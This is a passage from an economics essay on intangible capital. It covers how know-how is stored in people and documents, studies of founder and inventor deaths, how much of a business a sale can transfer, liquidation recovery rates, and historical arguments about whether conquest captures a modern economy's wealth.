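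Adding human capital to company know-how can double-count value, since the same people may hold both. Crouzet and colleagues list key employees' talent among the places where firms store organizational capital. Crouzet and Eberly note that official R&D capital, which statisticians estimate partly from researchers' pay, could equally be read as a stock of skilled labour.

Suppose an engineer's knowledge of the billing module at the dental software firm brings in $50,000 a year, and the firm pays her $20,000 of this in extra salary. The $20,000 counts toward her human capital, and the other $30,000 adds to the firm's profits and therefore its market value. These two amounts can be added without double counting. A cost-based estimate, however, uses what the firm spent to build up her knowledge, which may reflect the full $50,000. If it does, adding that estimate to her human capital would count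 the $20,000 twice. Under either method, the full $50,000 a year depends on her staying.

The table shows what each of the main figures measures.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 92% of S&P 500 share value | How far share prices exceed recorded tangible assets, after debts |
| 82% of the whole value of S&P 500 companies; 58% for listed companies worldwide | The same excess, compared with shares and debt together |
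| Over half of acquired assets in mergers | What buyers assign to the intangibles they can identify |
| About half of US public firms' capital | What intangibles cost to build, less depreciation |
| About 14% of the gap between market value and physical capital (2015, narrow definition) | Intangible capital without rents |
| 60% of national wealth | What today's workers can expect to earn |

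## Where know-how is held, and what is lost when people leave

When an engineer resigns, the firm loses her knowledge of the billing module unless she has written it down or taught it to a colleague. Crouzet and colleagues theorize more generally that the medium storing an intangible, such as a person or a document, affects how widely a firm can use it and how easily the firm can keep others from using it.

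### Storage media

A firm can often move information from one medium to another, though some may be lost. For example, a recording preserves more of a lecture than the lecturer's notes do.

A method that only a few experienced managers know is harder to spread than a program, which is easy to copy. A company that wants a better inventory system at one plant may have to transfer managers from another plant, where stock control then gets worse. But the same difficulty protects the company from imitation, because a competitor may have to hire the managers to get the method.

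The first three columns of the table come from Crouzet and colleagues. The last column applies their theory to a change of control.

| Intangible | Storage medium | What keeps others from using it | What a new controller needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents and blueprints | Patent application | Patent system | The document; courts, to stop competitors |
| Software and databases | Computers | Copyright | A working copy and the passwords |
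| Franchise agreements | Rules in a contract | Contract enforcement | Courts; franchisees who will renew |
| Customer lists and purchase agreements | Digital media, contracts or employees | Contract enforcement | The files; customers' goodwill; sometimes the sales staff |
| Organizational capital | Key employees' talent, manuals | Non-compete clauses, trade secrets | The employees' cooperation |
| Brands | Consumers, trademark media | Trademark system | Title to the trademark; consumers' good opinion |

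Anyone can learn what a published patent discloses without taking over the company that owns it. A new controller gains the right to stop others from using the invention. Brands are unusual because much of a brand is held outside the firm, in the memories of consumers, who may forget the name if the advertising stops.

Intangibles can disappear suddenly, although they do not wear out as machines do. Crouzet and colleagues compare corporate scandals, government expropriation and the departure of key employees to the natural disasters that destroy physical capital.

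Firms partly choose their storage media. A founder can keep a method to herself, or she can write it down and train others to use it, which lets the business grow but makes her easier to copy or replace. Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues (2022), in *A Model of Intangible Capital*, describe this choice mathematically:

value of the firm = A × N × x^ρ

founder's share: θ = δ × e^(−δx)

N is the amount of intangible capital, and x is the firm's span, the range of products, sites or markets in which it uses that capital. ρ runs from 0, for an intangible the firm can use in only one place at a time, to 1, for one that is fully non-rival within the firm. A reflects technology and the cost of renting physical capital. The founder keeps a share θ of the intangible, which shrinks as the firm expands, at a rate that depends on δ. Her best span is ρ/δ, which leaves her with a share of δ × e^(−ρ).

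Suppose A × N is 100 and δ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.5, the founder chooses a span of 1, and the firm is worth 100, of which she keeps 30%. If ρ is 1, she doubles the span and the firm is worth 200. She keeps only 18%, but her part grows from 30 to 37. If she then left with her share of the intangible, a new controller operating at the same span would have about 70 in the first case and 163 in the second. These numbers depend on a formula the economists chose for convenience, but the economists also show that the founder's share falls as ρ rises under a wider class of formulas.

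Outside investors face much the same problem as a new controller. They hesitate to finance a business whose value depends on what its founder knows, because she could leave or demand better terms once they have paid. A biotech startup may therefore file patents before it looks for money. This suggests that businesses with outside investors have often moved more of their know-how into documents and contracts, where a new controller can access it.

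### Tacit knowledge and team routines

Written records preserve only the knowledge that people can put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognize a familiar face, for example, but cannot explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the rule that cyclists follow to keep their balance. For a given lean, they steer along a curve whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of their speed, so the curve is tighter when they ride slowly. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and nobody learns to ride by reading it.

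A support engineer at the dental software firm may be able to guess which part of the program has failed from a receptionist's vague complaint. Written notes on the last fifty faults she fixed would help a new colleague, but he might still not recognize the next one. He would learn faster by sitting next to her for a few months. Someone who takes control of the firm and gets all its documents may therefore still need the people who wrote them.

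Some know-how is spread across several people. When a system fails at night, the support desk may know which engineer to wake, but only the engineer knows which server to restart, and only a colleague in sales knows which clinics open early and need a call. None of them could describe the whole routine, and each relies on the others to do their part without being asked. An engineer who moves to a competitor therefore cannot take the routine with her, and a new controller could not reconstruct it by questioning her, even if she wanted to help.

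### Deaths of founders and early employees

People often leave firms that are already in trouble, so comparing firms that lost staff with firms that did not would exaggerate the damage. Many economists study premature deaths instead, because their timing usually has little to do with how the business is doing.

The largest losses come from the deaths of founders. Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied nearly 1,500 such deaths and found lasting damage to growth and profitability. Small startups were more likely to close, while in larger ones sales fell by about 60% on average. Even firms more than eight years old suffered a large and persistent fall in sales. The data come from the tax records of 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015 (Monash Business School, *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, 2021). Becker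 and Hvide defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm when it started.

Some of this damage could come from the upheaval of losing any boss. To check, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who had not. The founders' deaths did much more harm. The damage was smaller when the founder had put up money but did not work in the business.

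*Do entrepreneurs matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) summarizes an earlier pilot study of 341 firms whose majority owner had died. Over four years, these firms lost 60% of their sales but only 17% of their jobs, so sales per job fell by roughly half.

A company can lose other people's trust when it loses its founder. Medeiros Junior studied startups in Brazil and found that a founder's death reduced their credit by 63%, mainly when the founder was also a manager. A new controller could inherit the accounts and loan agreements but still have to earn the bank's trust.

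Ordinary employees matter too, if they joined early enough. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) compares about 25,000 US startups that had lost a member of their initial team with similar startups that had not. The death of an early joiner, someone hired in the first year who was not a founder, reduced employment and revenue by about 6%, and the firms had not recovered ten years later. After the death of someone hired in the second year, firms recovered within two or three years.

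Choi and colleagues conclude that early staff carry some of the firm's organizational capital. Their results also provide context for the 60% figure, because even firms that lost an early joiner kept about 94% of their revenue, presumably because colleagues could cover most of the work.

### Deaths of inventors

Patents list their inventors by name, which lets economists see who worked with whom. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied 4,714 US inventors who died at 60 or younger. They paired each one with a living inventor of the same age who had filed the same number of patent applications, and compared the two inventors' past collaborators. Eight years later, those who had lost a collaborator were earning 4% less, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower.

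The loss was specific to the partnership. Inventors at the same firm who had never worked with the person who died were not harmed, and produced slightly more patents than before. Among collaborators, the loss was greater for those who had worked with that person a lot. It was much smaller when Jaravel and colleagues counted only patents that did not involve the person who died.

The evidence suggested that inventors who worked well together had learned to do so over several projects, rather than having suited each other from the start. A new controller could hire equally able replacements within months, but they would need time working together to become as productive as the old team.

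The losses were about as large when one inventor worked at a university and the other at a company. A party that took over only the company would therefore still depend on the inventor at the university.

### How firms replace people

Deaths of founders are an extreme case. A later draft by Becker and Hvide covered 205 deaths of majority owners. Firms with only five to eight employees in the year before the death fell in the second-largest fifth of the sample. Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth, though they note that those firms varied so much that an effect would be hard to detect. The published study covered many more deaths and did find large effects in larger startups, but its sample was still young firms, most of them small.

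Established companies lose people all the time and carry on. A company that replaces 12% of its staff each year, with everyone equally likely to leave, will have about 28% of its original staff after ten years. Its routines can survive because newcomers learn them from existing staff.

The best evidence that companies can protect themselves from losing know-how when people leave comes from Germany. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2026) studied the unexpected deaths of 845 inventors and the later work of about 3,500 people who had patented with them. Losing a collaborator at another organization reduced a survivor's patents by 8%, or by 14% after adjusting for quality, but losing one at the survivor's own organization had almost no effect.

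Poege and colleagues attribute the difference to documentation and hiring. When an inventor died, the survivors' output rose in organizations that were good at recording and sharing what their inventors knew and at recruiting replacements. It fell considerably in organizations that were bad at both. Good documentation and hiring did not always prevent losses, since the death of a highly productive colleague did lasting harm to the survivors' output.

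These results are hard to reconcile with the American ones. Jaravel and colleagues found about the same loss across organizations as in their whole sample, which suggests that employers did little to reduce it. The companies that employed the German inventors differed greatly in their ability to replace them, so an average may be a poor guide to any one employer.

Replacing a founder can also improve a business. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) found that replacing founders improved the performance of startups backed by venture capital. Investors tend to replace founders when things are going badly, which makes replacement look harmful, so the study used changes in 14 US states' laws on non-compete clauses, which affected how easily startups could recruit outside executives. The investors in these startups could choose when to replace a founder and look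 for a successor first, whereas a death gives a firm no time to prepare.

### Losing many people at once

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the loss of one person while everyone else stays. Jaravel and colleagues point out that a coworker's death may have no effect simply because the firm can replace that coworker, even if inventors at the firm depend heavily on one another. A firm that can lose any one of its twenty engineers without harm might still be harmed by losing all twenty.

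A change of control can lead many people to leave within months. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, followed 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech US startups bought between 1990 and 2011. In the first year after the purchase, 34% of them left, compared with 12% of similar people the buyers had hired directly. The gap narrowed in later years. High earners, who usually have better offers elsewhere, were especially likely to leave.

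The 34% leaves out founders, other staff who had joined the startup in its first quarter, and roughly 10% of employees who did not stay with the buyer for two quarters. Adding back that 10% would bring the share who left to about two-fifths. Kim could not tell resignations from dismissals, so some of those who left may have been people the buyer did not want.

In the published version of Kim's study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the gap was smaller when the founders stayed and when the buyer ran the startup as a separate unit. It was also smaller for people who had worked at the startup longer.

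Suppose two engineers at the dental software firm can each repair the billing module, and each has a 34% chance of leaving within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that both leave is about 12%. If they always make the same choice, perhaps because they share an opinion of the new owner, the chance is 34%. Training a second person protects well against illness or a better job offer, but it helps much less when both people have the same reason to leave.

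A routine that needs five particular people is more likely to survive if they decide together whether to stay. If each has a 34% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all five remain is 13% if they decide independently and 66% if they stay or leave as a group. If each has a 12% chance of leaving and they decide independently, it is 53%. But a group that leaves together can take the working routine to a competitor.

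*Who leaves or stays after a start-up is acquired?* (Ballard, 2024) recounts Kim's description of what happened after the drug company Lilly bought Hybritech, a maker of diagnostic tests, in the 1980s. Most of Hybritech's senior managers left soon after the sale because the two companies' cultures clashed, and many of them used what they knew about Hybritech's technology to start new businesses. Lilly could not build the diagnostics business it had planned.

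Bankruptcy breaks up teams. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that US inventors who depended on teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. Their know-how survived the bankruptcy, but buyers of the old firm's equipment did not necessarily acquire that know-how.

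If one member of a team leaves, the others can train a replacement, but if everyone leaves, the replacements have only the documents and nobody to tell them which parts are out of date. The loss is therefore likely to grow faster than the number of departures, especially once the last person who understands something has left.

### People and buildings

The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings, so the effects of losing people and losing physical capital can be compared directly. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) estimated the effect of each loss on scientific output.

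| Loss | Immediate fall in output | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of buildings and other physical capital | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Losing a tenth of the scientists did four times as much immediate damage to output as losing a tenth of the physical capital, and the damage lasted. Dismissing star scientists did far more harm than dismissing others.

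Research now depends much more on expensive equipment, so a bomb might do more harm to a modern physics laboratory, and probably would to a factory or a power station. The comparison is still useful because the state already controlled the universities when it dismissed the scientists. Many of them continued their work abroad, so the German universities lost their knowledge but science as a whole did not.

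In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill asked why countries recover so quickly after an invading army has burned or carried off almost everything movable. He answered that people continually use up and replace most capital. By his reckoning, most of England's wealth, measured by value, was less than a year old. After an invasion, the inhabitants have to do much the same work as in peacetime, but with less to live on.

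Mill said this depends on enough of the working population surviving the war and the hunger that follows, with their skills and knowledge intact. He also assumed that the land was still usable and that the more durable buildings were mostly standing.

His reasoning applies well to intangible capital. If organizational capital loses 20% of its value a year, as researchers commonly assume, a firm has to replace about half of it every three years to stay where it is. A firm that still has its staff can do this as part of its ordinary work, but if the staff have left, their replacements must first learn what the old staff knew.

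The inhabitants in Mill's example also have a strong reason to rebuild, because they will live in the houses and eat the harvest. Coerced workers might have the same skills but much less reason to use them well.

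## What a lawful sale hands over, whole or in pieces

A seller who wants a good price has a reason to help the buyer learn the business. Before Sara Seed bought Amazing Crêpes, a small restaurant in Whitefish, Montana, in 2018, she worked there for months as an employee. The founders went through the accounts with her, explained how they had developed the recipes and introduced her to longtime customers (Horwich, 2022, *From crêpes to Cargill*). One founder came back to help during her first tourist rush. Seed estimates that about two-thirds of the price was for intangibles, mostly the restaurant's name and reputation.

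A contract alone could have given her the name and the recipes. The founders taught her how to use them, and someone who took control of the restaurant against their will would not have had that help.

### The part of a business that its owner can sell

Bhandari, Martellini and McGrattan (2025), in *Capital Reallocation and Private Firm Dynamics*, use a model of private firms to estimate how much of a business an owner can pass on. Each firm produces according to this formula:

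output = z × k^α × b^β × n^γ

The owner's skill, z, is how much she produces from given inputs, and she cannot sell it. Business capital, k, consists of intangibles such as the customer base and the trade name. She can sell k, but only all at once and to one buyer. The other two inputs are labour, n, and fixed assets, b, such as equipment and office space. Any owner can hire or rent these at the going rate.

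The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. Bhandari and colleagues set α at 0.125 and both β and γ at 0.35, so an owner who chooses the most profitable amounts of b and n spends 35% of output on each. Substituting those amounts into the formula makes output proportional to z^(1/0.3) × k^(0.125/0.3), or roughly z^3.3 × k^0.42.

Skill therefore affects output much more than business capital does, so how much a new controller gets from a business depends heavily on how good they are at running it. An owner who doubles her business capital produces only about a third more. If she sells to someone who would produce 10% less from the same inputs, the buyer will also hire fewer people and rent less space, and output will fall by about 30%. A buyer who would produce 10% more from the same inputs will produce about 37% more than she did.

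In the model, the price of a business depends only on how much business capital it has. Suppose two dentists have equally valuable patient lists and practice names, which would sell for $1 million per practice. One practice is worth $4 million to its owner, and the other is worth $10 million because its owner is much better at running it. The transferable share, the part of a business's total value that its owner can pass to someone else, is 25% for the first practice and 10% for the second.

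### Evidence from tax records

Business capital rarely appears in company accounts unless someone buys it. But when a business is sold in the US, the buyer and seller must tell the tax authority how the price divides among types of asset. Sellers usually pay less tax if more of the price counts as intangible, while buyers can write off equipment faster than goodwill. Bhandari and colleagues argue that these opposing interests make the reported split fairly reliable.

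One study examined sales of S corporations, whose profits the US taxes as the personal income of their owners. In about 51,000 sales with matched buyers and sellers, intangibles made up a median of 69% of the price, excluding cash and securities. The middle half of sales ranged from 32% to 89%. Horwich reports that earlier research by Bhandari and McGrattan found a median of 64%, with industry figures from 42% for accommodation and food to 86% for finance and insurance.

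These percentages cover only what the owner sold. Bhandari and colleagues used the model to estimate the rest, choosing its parameters to fit sale prices, the sizes of buyers and sellers, and the growth of firms as they age. They needed a model partly because businesses for sale are unusual. Less able owners are more likely to sell, and in the model, owners who give up their businesses typically earn about half as much as those who continue.

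Together, the businesses in the model are worth 2.66 times their yearly output, and owners could sell business capital worth 0.58 times yearly output, so the transferable share is 22%. The share is only 14% for the median business, which means more valuable businesses tend to have a larger transferable share. One business in twenty has a share below 7%, and one in twenty has a share above 39%.

The remaining 78% does not disappear in a sale. Much of it is the owner's skill, which she can use to start another business. The total also includes the firm's growth prospects but leaves out equipment and premises, because owners in the model rent them. A party that seized such a business might get the equipment as well, and could keep more of the total if the owner agreed to continue running it.

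The estimate depends on the model's details. In a draft from February 2025, Bhandari and colleagues put the transferable share at 27%. In that draft's model, owners had a chance to trade about once a year, compared with about every 168 days in the September version, which produced the 22%. Bhandari and colleagues have since revised the paper again.

The September model also sets prices too high. Its median business sells for 4.25 times the seller's yearly payroll, compared with 3.13 times in the tax data, so the true transferable share may be below 22%. The model assumes owners can always hire labour at the going wage, so it leaves out what a buyer loses when experienced staff quit, as many did after the startup acquisitions Kim studied.

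### Private firms and listed companies

Most S corporations have only one or two owners, who usually run the business themselves. Most shareholders of a large listed company play no part in running it. They hire executives, and the executives' skill stays with the company when a shareholder sells.

In Bhandari and colleagues' comparison, the shares of US listed companies were worth 2.73 times the companies' yearly output on average between 2000 and 2020, close to the 2.66 for private businesses. But a shareholder in a listed company can sell her whole stake in seconds, and the shares will be worth as much to the buyer as they were to her, so she can pass on close to 100% of their value.

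That figure is too high for a change of control. An ordinary share sale leaves the same managers in charge, and most employees never hear of it. A new controller who replaces the managers or changes the company's aims may lose people the old shareholders would have kept. But the 22% shouldn't be applied to the whole economy. Private firms earn over half of US business income, but some are large and have professional managers. Cargill, a family-owned food company with 155,000 employees, would be in much less danger from losing one owner than a crêpe restaurant would.

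### Machines from closed aircraft factories

When a business closes, its owners or creditors sell whatever assets can be sold separately. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, studied equipment sales from three aerospace plants in southern California that shut down in the 1990s. Adjusted for inflation, defense spending on aerospace more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to its 1977 level by 1995. Because the plants closed for lack of orders and sold all their equipment, buyers had little reason to fear that they were being offered only the bad machines.

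More than 1,000 buyers paid a total of $18.7 million for over 20,000 lots. For 129 of the more expensive lots, Ramey and Shapiro also knew what the plant had originally paid and when. They estimated that equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Even machine tools, which usually have a good second-hand market, sold for less than 40 cents. The discount was still large after they adjusted for the equipment's age.

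Other aerospace companies paid more than outsiders and bought about a quarter of the equipment, roughly 30 times their share of US spending on new equipment. Outsiders often had no use for the features that had made a machine expensive. One company bought a wind tunnel that could produce winds of up to 270 miles per hour and rented it out for $900 an hour. Most of its customers, who included architects and bicycle helmet designers, needed much slower winds.

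In the extreme case, a gantry profiler that a company had bought for $5 million sold at auction for $2,500. The machine is at least 75 feet long and cuts large sections of wings and fuselages.

The firms also took several years to close the plants, and much of the equipment stood partly idle before anyone bought it. None of the firms had sold its buildings when Ramey and Shapiro wrote. Owners of old factories often demolish them, because removing asbestos and meeting other environmental standards can cost more than a buyer would pay.

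These were specialized plants in a shrinking industry, but the losses are also large elsewhere. Kermani and Ma (2023), in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, estimated that fixed assets such as buildings and machines fetch 35% of their recorded cost, net of depreciation, when liquidated in the average industry. Average recovery rates ranged from 4% for car dealers to 62% for transportation services.

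An asset has high specificity if it loses much of its value when it moves to another use or user. *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms*, an earlier version of Kermani and Ma's study, found that physical attributes such as mobility, durability and standardization account for about 40% of the differences between industries in recovery rates for fixed assets. For example, a buyer can drive a delivery van away, but a furnace built into a factory may be worth less than it costs to remove.

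### The dispute over intangibles

Kermani and Ma also found that intangibles other than goodwill recovered a surprisingly high 32% of their recorded value in the average industry, nearly as much as fixed assets. They concluded that growing investment in intangibles had not greatly reduced companies' liquidation values.

Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) reject this conclusion in *Intangible Asset Specificity*. Both pairs of researchers used estimates from US companies that had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganize and stay in business. Such a company must show that any creditor who objects to its plan would get at least as much as in a liquidation. It therefore lists its assets and estimates what each would fetch, usually with help from a valuation expert.

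Dividing the liquidation estimates by the values in a company's accounts can overstate the recovery rate, because the accounts leave out most of the intangibles the company has built itself, while the estimates can include both those and the ones it has bought. Suppose a company has spent 100 on building its own brand and 20 on buying another, and expects to get 12 for the two together. It would recover 10% of what it spent, but dividing 12 by the recorded 20 gives a recovery rate of 60%.

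The error can be very large. One company in the data, Foreland Corporation, expected to recover $50,000 from intangibles recorded in its accounts at $1, which implies a recovery rate of 5,000,000%. Kermani and Ma left this case out. Payne-Mann and Sloan estimated that Foreland had invested about $2 million in unrecorded intangibles, which brings the rate below 3%.

Companies with no recorded intangibles cause the opposite problem. Calculating their recovery rate would mean dividing by zero, so Kermani and Ma could not include them in the average, even those that had spent heavily on intangibles and expected to recover nothing.

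Payne-Mann and Sloan corrected for both problems by adding an estimate of each company's unrecorded intangibles, using the Peters and Taylor convention for R&D and overhead. They illustrated the correction with three airlines.

| | AMR (parent of American Airlines) | Frontier | Mesa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded intangibles | $869 million | None | None |
| Estimated unrecorded intangibles | $3,561 million | $195 million | $119 million |
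| Expected recovery | $3,945 million | $20 million | None listed |
| Kermani and Ma's recovery rate | 421% | No rate | No rate |
| Corrected recovery rate | 89% | 10% | 0% |

AMR's recorded intangibles came from earlier acquisitions, the last major one being TWA in 2001. Amortization and write-downs had since reduced their recorded value from $2.7 billion to $869 million. The company expected $3,656 million for its routes, airport slots and gates, or 421% of that recorded value. It also expected $289 million from other intangibles that had no recorded value. Payne-Mann and Sloan added the two amounts and divided the total by AMR's $4,430 million of recorded and unrecorded intangibles, which gives 89%. Elsewhere in the paper they report 83%, which leaves out the $289 million.

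They then applied the correction to 327 bankruptcies. Kermani and Ma's average rate for all intangibles, including goodwill, had been 25% across industries. Correcting individual cases and changing the sample raised it to 38%, but adding the unrecorded intangibles and the companies that previously had no rate reduced it to 2.85%.

### How firm the 3% figure is

The criticism of the old rates is convincing, because a recovery rate is meaningless if the recovery includes assets whose cost is missing. The new average is less certain because it depends on the 30% share of overhead in the Peters and Taylor convention. If 20% were more accurate, the estimated stock of unrecorded intangibles would shrink by at most a third, and the average recovery rate would rise to no more than 4.3%.

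A bigger uncertainty is how to treat missing entries. The liquidation estimates for 161 of the 327 companies did not mention intangibles, and Payne-Mann and Sloan counted the recovery for those companies as zero. They acknowledge that some may have left out small amounts. The average recovery across companies, not industries, is 3.3%. Excluding the 161 companies would raise it to about 6.4%, still far below the old figure.

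Most of the other errors they identify would make even the corrected rates too high. The database they used often records airlines' and utilities' overhead as a direct cost of providing service, so the Peters and Taylor method misses much of what these companies spent on intangibles. Only two industries have corrected averages above 10%: air transportation, at 25%, and electricity and gas, at 37%.

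Companies also write down failing assets before going bankrupt. If a company reduces the recorded value of a trademark from 100 to 20 and then sells it for 10, the recovery rate is 50%, although the buyer paid only a tenth of the trademark's original cost. In the companies that Payne-Mann and Sloan studied, write-downs began to rise sharply about two years before bankruptcy.

Anvil Holdings, a textile company, shows how write-downs can mislead researchers. It recorded its intangibles at $1.6 million and expected to recover half of that. Kermani and Ma assumed that about 85% of the recorded amount was worthless goodwill, as was typical of the industry, and that the whole recovery came from the other 15%, which gave a recovery rate of 332%. But Anvil had written off all its goodwill in 2004, two years before it went bankrupt, so the rate should have been 50% even before any correction for unrecorded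 intangibles.

Recovery rates also differ by type of intangible. Payne-Mann and Sloan estimated how much an extra dollar of each type adds to expected recovery, excluding airlines, utilities and communications companies.

| Type of intangible | Added recovery per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| Recorded intangibles other than goodwill | 13 cents |
| Recorded goodwill | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Unrecorded intangibles from R&D | 3 cents |
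| Unrecorded intangibles from overhead | 1 cent |

This order makes sense given where firms store each type. Recorded intangibles other than goodwill include patents and trademarks, which a company can sell by signing a document. Overhead pays for routines and working relationships, which a liquidator cannot sell once the staff have gone.

Payne-Mann and Sloan warn against relying on any of the industry averages for intangibles, including their own. Kermani and Ma's industry averages did not help predict the rates for individual companies. After the correction, and without the three industries with the worst data, the averages predicted those rates only weakly.

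The 2.85% is also an average of rates, so a small company counts as much as a large one in the same industry. For example, the corrected rates for the three airlines average 33%, but AMR is so much larger than the other two that the three together would recover 84% of their combined investment. If large companies elsewhere also have unusually saleable intangibles, liquidation could recover well over 3% of all intangible investment.

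However, AMR's recovery is weak evidence about know-how, because its slots and routes are permissions to land at certain airports and fly between certain places. Another airline can use them at once with its own pilots and planes, as long as the authorities keep enforcing them. Most companies have nothing comparable to sell.

### What whole companies would fetch in pieces

The dispute matters less for estimates of what a whole company would fetch in liquidation. Payne-Mann and Sloan applied their recovery rates to listed US companies outside finance and compared the result with the companies' market value, including debt. The companies' non-cash assets would have fetched 40% of that value in 1990, but only 16% in 2016. Kermani and Ma's original rates would have given about 18% for 2016. The difference is small because those rates apply only to recorded intangibles, which are small compared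 with the market value of most companies.

A buyer of all the separate assets would therefore have received about a sixth of the value investors placed on the working companies. Intangible capital is only part of the missing five-sixths. The rest includes the discount on used buildings and machines, and economic rents, which a company's separate assets may not be able to earn.

The 16% is also not directly comparable with the 22% for private firms, and the two are similar by coincidence. The 16% is the value of nearly everything in a listed company except cash, after the company has stopped operating. The 22% is the value of the intangibles an owner can sell while her business is still running, not including her equipment.

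### Why price can understate use

These estimates all rely on prices, but a new controller may care more about what an asset can do. An example from Bhandari and colleagues shows how far price and use can diverge. Thirty owners each have one unit of business capital. Twenty can produce one unit of output from each unit of capital, while the other ten can produce nothing. The ten want to sell, and because there are more buyers than sellers, each gets a price of one, the full value of what the buyer can produce with that unit.

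Suppose twenty owners want to sell and only ten buyers can use the capital. Sellers would undercut each other until the price reached zero, but each of those buyers could still produce one unit of output from each unit of capital. Anyone who looked only at the price would conclude that the capital was worthless.

Something similar happened to the aircraft factories' equipment. The end of the Cold War left many aerospace companies with too many machines at once, so the buyers best able to use the gantry profiler were less likely to want another one. According to Ramey and Shapiro, finding a buyer whose needs match a specialized machine is slow and expensive, and an impatient firm may sell at auction to whoever turns up. The $2,500 profiler could presumably still cut wings. A controller that took over the factory intact would have had the use of a $5 million machine if it wanted to build aircraft,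 and otherwise only several tons of metal.

The bankruptcy figures are also weak because most of them are estimates for sales that never happened. The companies making the estimates hoped to stay in business and had a reason to estimate low, since a low liquidation value makes it easier to show that creditors will do better under the reorganization plan. For fixed assets, the estimates do not look wildly wrong, because the 35% average is close to the 28 cents per dollar that buyers paid for aerospace equipment. That comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures of cost, and there is no equally good check for intangibles.

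Bankrupt companies also differ from the businesses that a new controller would most want, because some of their intangibles had lost their value long before the liquidation. Suppose a company spent 100 on a brand that customers came to dislike. By the time the company went bankrupt, the brand was worth only 30 to it, and a buyer then paid 3. The recovery rate is 3%, but the sale lost 90% of the brand's remaining value. The other 70 was lost before the change of control, and a party that took over a healthy company would not suffer that loss.

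Software can sell for a low price even if it is excellent. If the dental software firm closed, the most likely buyers of its code would be competitors that already had their own scheduling programs, and they might offer very little. But someone who needed such a program, and had engineers to maintain it, could run it for thousands of clinics.

A low price is a better guide to how much value survives in the firm's routines than in its code and profiler, because the routines end when the staff leave, while the code and profiler still exist.

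## What survives seizure by force or decree

Unlike a liquidator, who sells a firm's assets after the staff have gone, someone who seizes a working business or a whole country usually finds the staff still there. But they have not agreed to work for him, and some suppliers, customers and lenders are out of his reach. Writers on war and economics have disagreed for more than a century about how much a conqueror can get from a modern economy.

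### The argument that conquest destroys wealth

In *The Great Illusion* (1909), the journalist Norman Angell argued that modern wealth rests on credit and contracts, so a conqueror who tries to take it will destroy it. He imagined a German army carrying off the gold in the Bank of England. Every other British bank depended on the Bank of England, so depositors would rush to withdraw their money and all the banks would stop paying. Because traders around the world settled their debts in London, the losses would soon reach Germany, and Angell expected them to be many times the value of the gold.

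He also imagined Britain seizing the port of Hamburg. Bonds and shares backed by the port's income would become worthless, and the German banks and insurers that held them would fail while still owing money to London. If the British government then tried to borrow to repair the port, lenders would demand ruinous interest because they had just seen it cancel everyone's claims to the port, and buyers would stay away for the same reason. Britain could restore the port's value only by returning it to its owners.

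An accountant Angell knew suggested that Germany could make the British work for slave rations and keep the profits. Angell replied that the profits came from people riding on trains, eating well and going to music halls, so if the conquerors stopped the British from spending, there would be no profits to take.

These arguments work better for financial claims than for physical output. The cranes in Hamburg can unload ships even if the port's bonds are worthless, and an occupier can order trucks from a factory whatever its shares are worth. Angell knew that a conqueror might replace the lost customers with his own spending, but he thought production involved too many countries for one army to control. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, took the more moderate view that conquest could bring some economic gain, but considerably less than the cost of the war.

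By about 1990, scholars who doubted that conquest pays had shifted their arguments from credit to knowledge. Brooks (1999) reviews these arguments in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*. Carl Kaysen and others reasoned that much of a rich country's wealth is now what its people know, and that nationalism will lead them to withhold it from an invader. Stephen Van Evera thought an occupier's policing would damage the economy even if everyone came to work. An advanced economy needs a free press, foreign travel, computers and photocopiers, but an occupier has to restrict them because they also spread subversive ideas.

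Brooks did not find either argument convincing enough and added several that don't depend on popular resistance. Some concern people and money:

- **Flight.** The most skilled people are often the best able to leave, though an invader who closes the borders quickly can stop most of them. Money is harder to stop. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, its forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks and found that the deposits had already gone abroad.
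- **Supervision.** A guard can see whether a farm worker is digging. He can't easily tell whether an engineer who is staring at a wall is solving a problem or doing nothing. An occupier therefore has to watch skilled workers more closely, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation.
- **Investment.** New products need investors who will risk their money, and an invader has no believable way to promise that he won't confiscate the proceeds. He can invest his own country's money, but then he has less to invest at home.

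Seizure can also disrupt production that crosses borders. A car's engine, body panels, suspension and transmission may come from four countries. An invader who captures the transmission factory must build or convert plants to make the other parts, or buy them abroad. The invader could also sell the transmissions to the carmaker that used them before, but that carmaker will start looking for another supplier because an air raid or economic sanctions could cut off deliveries. Companies also share research with foreign partners, who may be just as reluctant to keep working with a seized company.

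Brooks drew these conclusions from economic theory and studies of firms, because nobody had conquered a knowledge-based economy. He acknowledged that none of the arguments was decisive alone. Most of the losses he described would take years to appear. If a country's engineers stop inventing, its factories can keep making last year's products for some time, whereas a missing part can stop an assembly line within days.

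### Why rich countries may be easier to coerce

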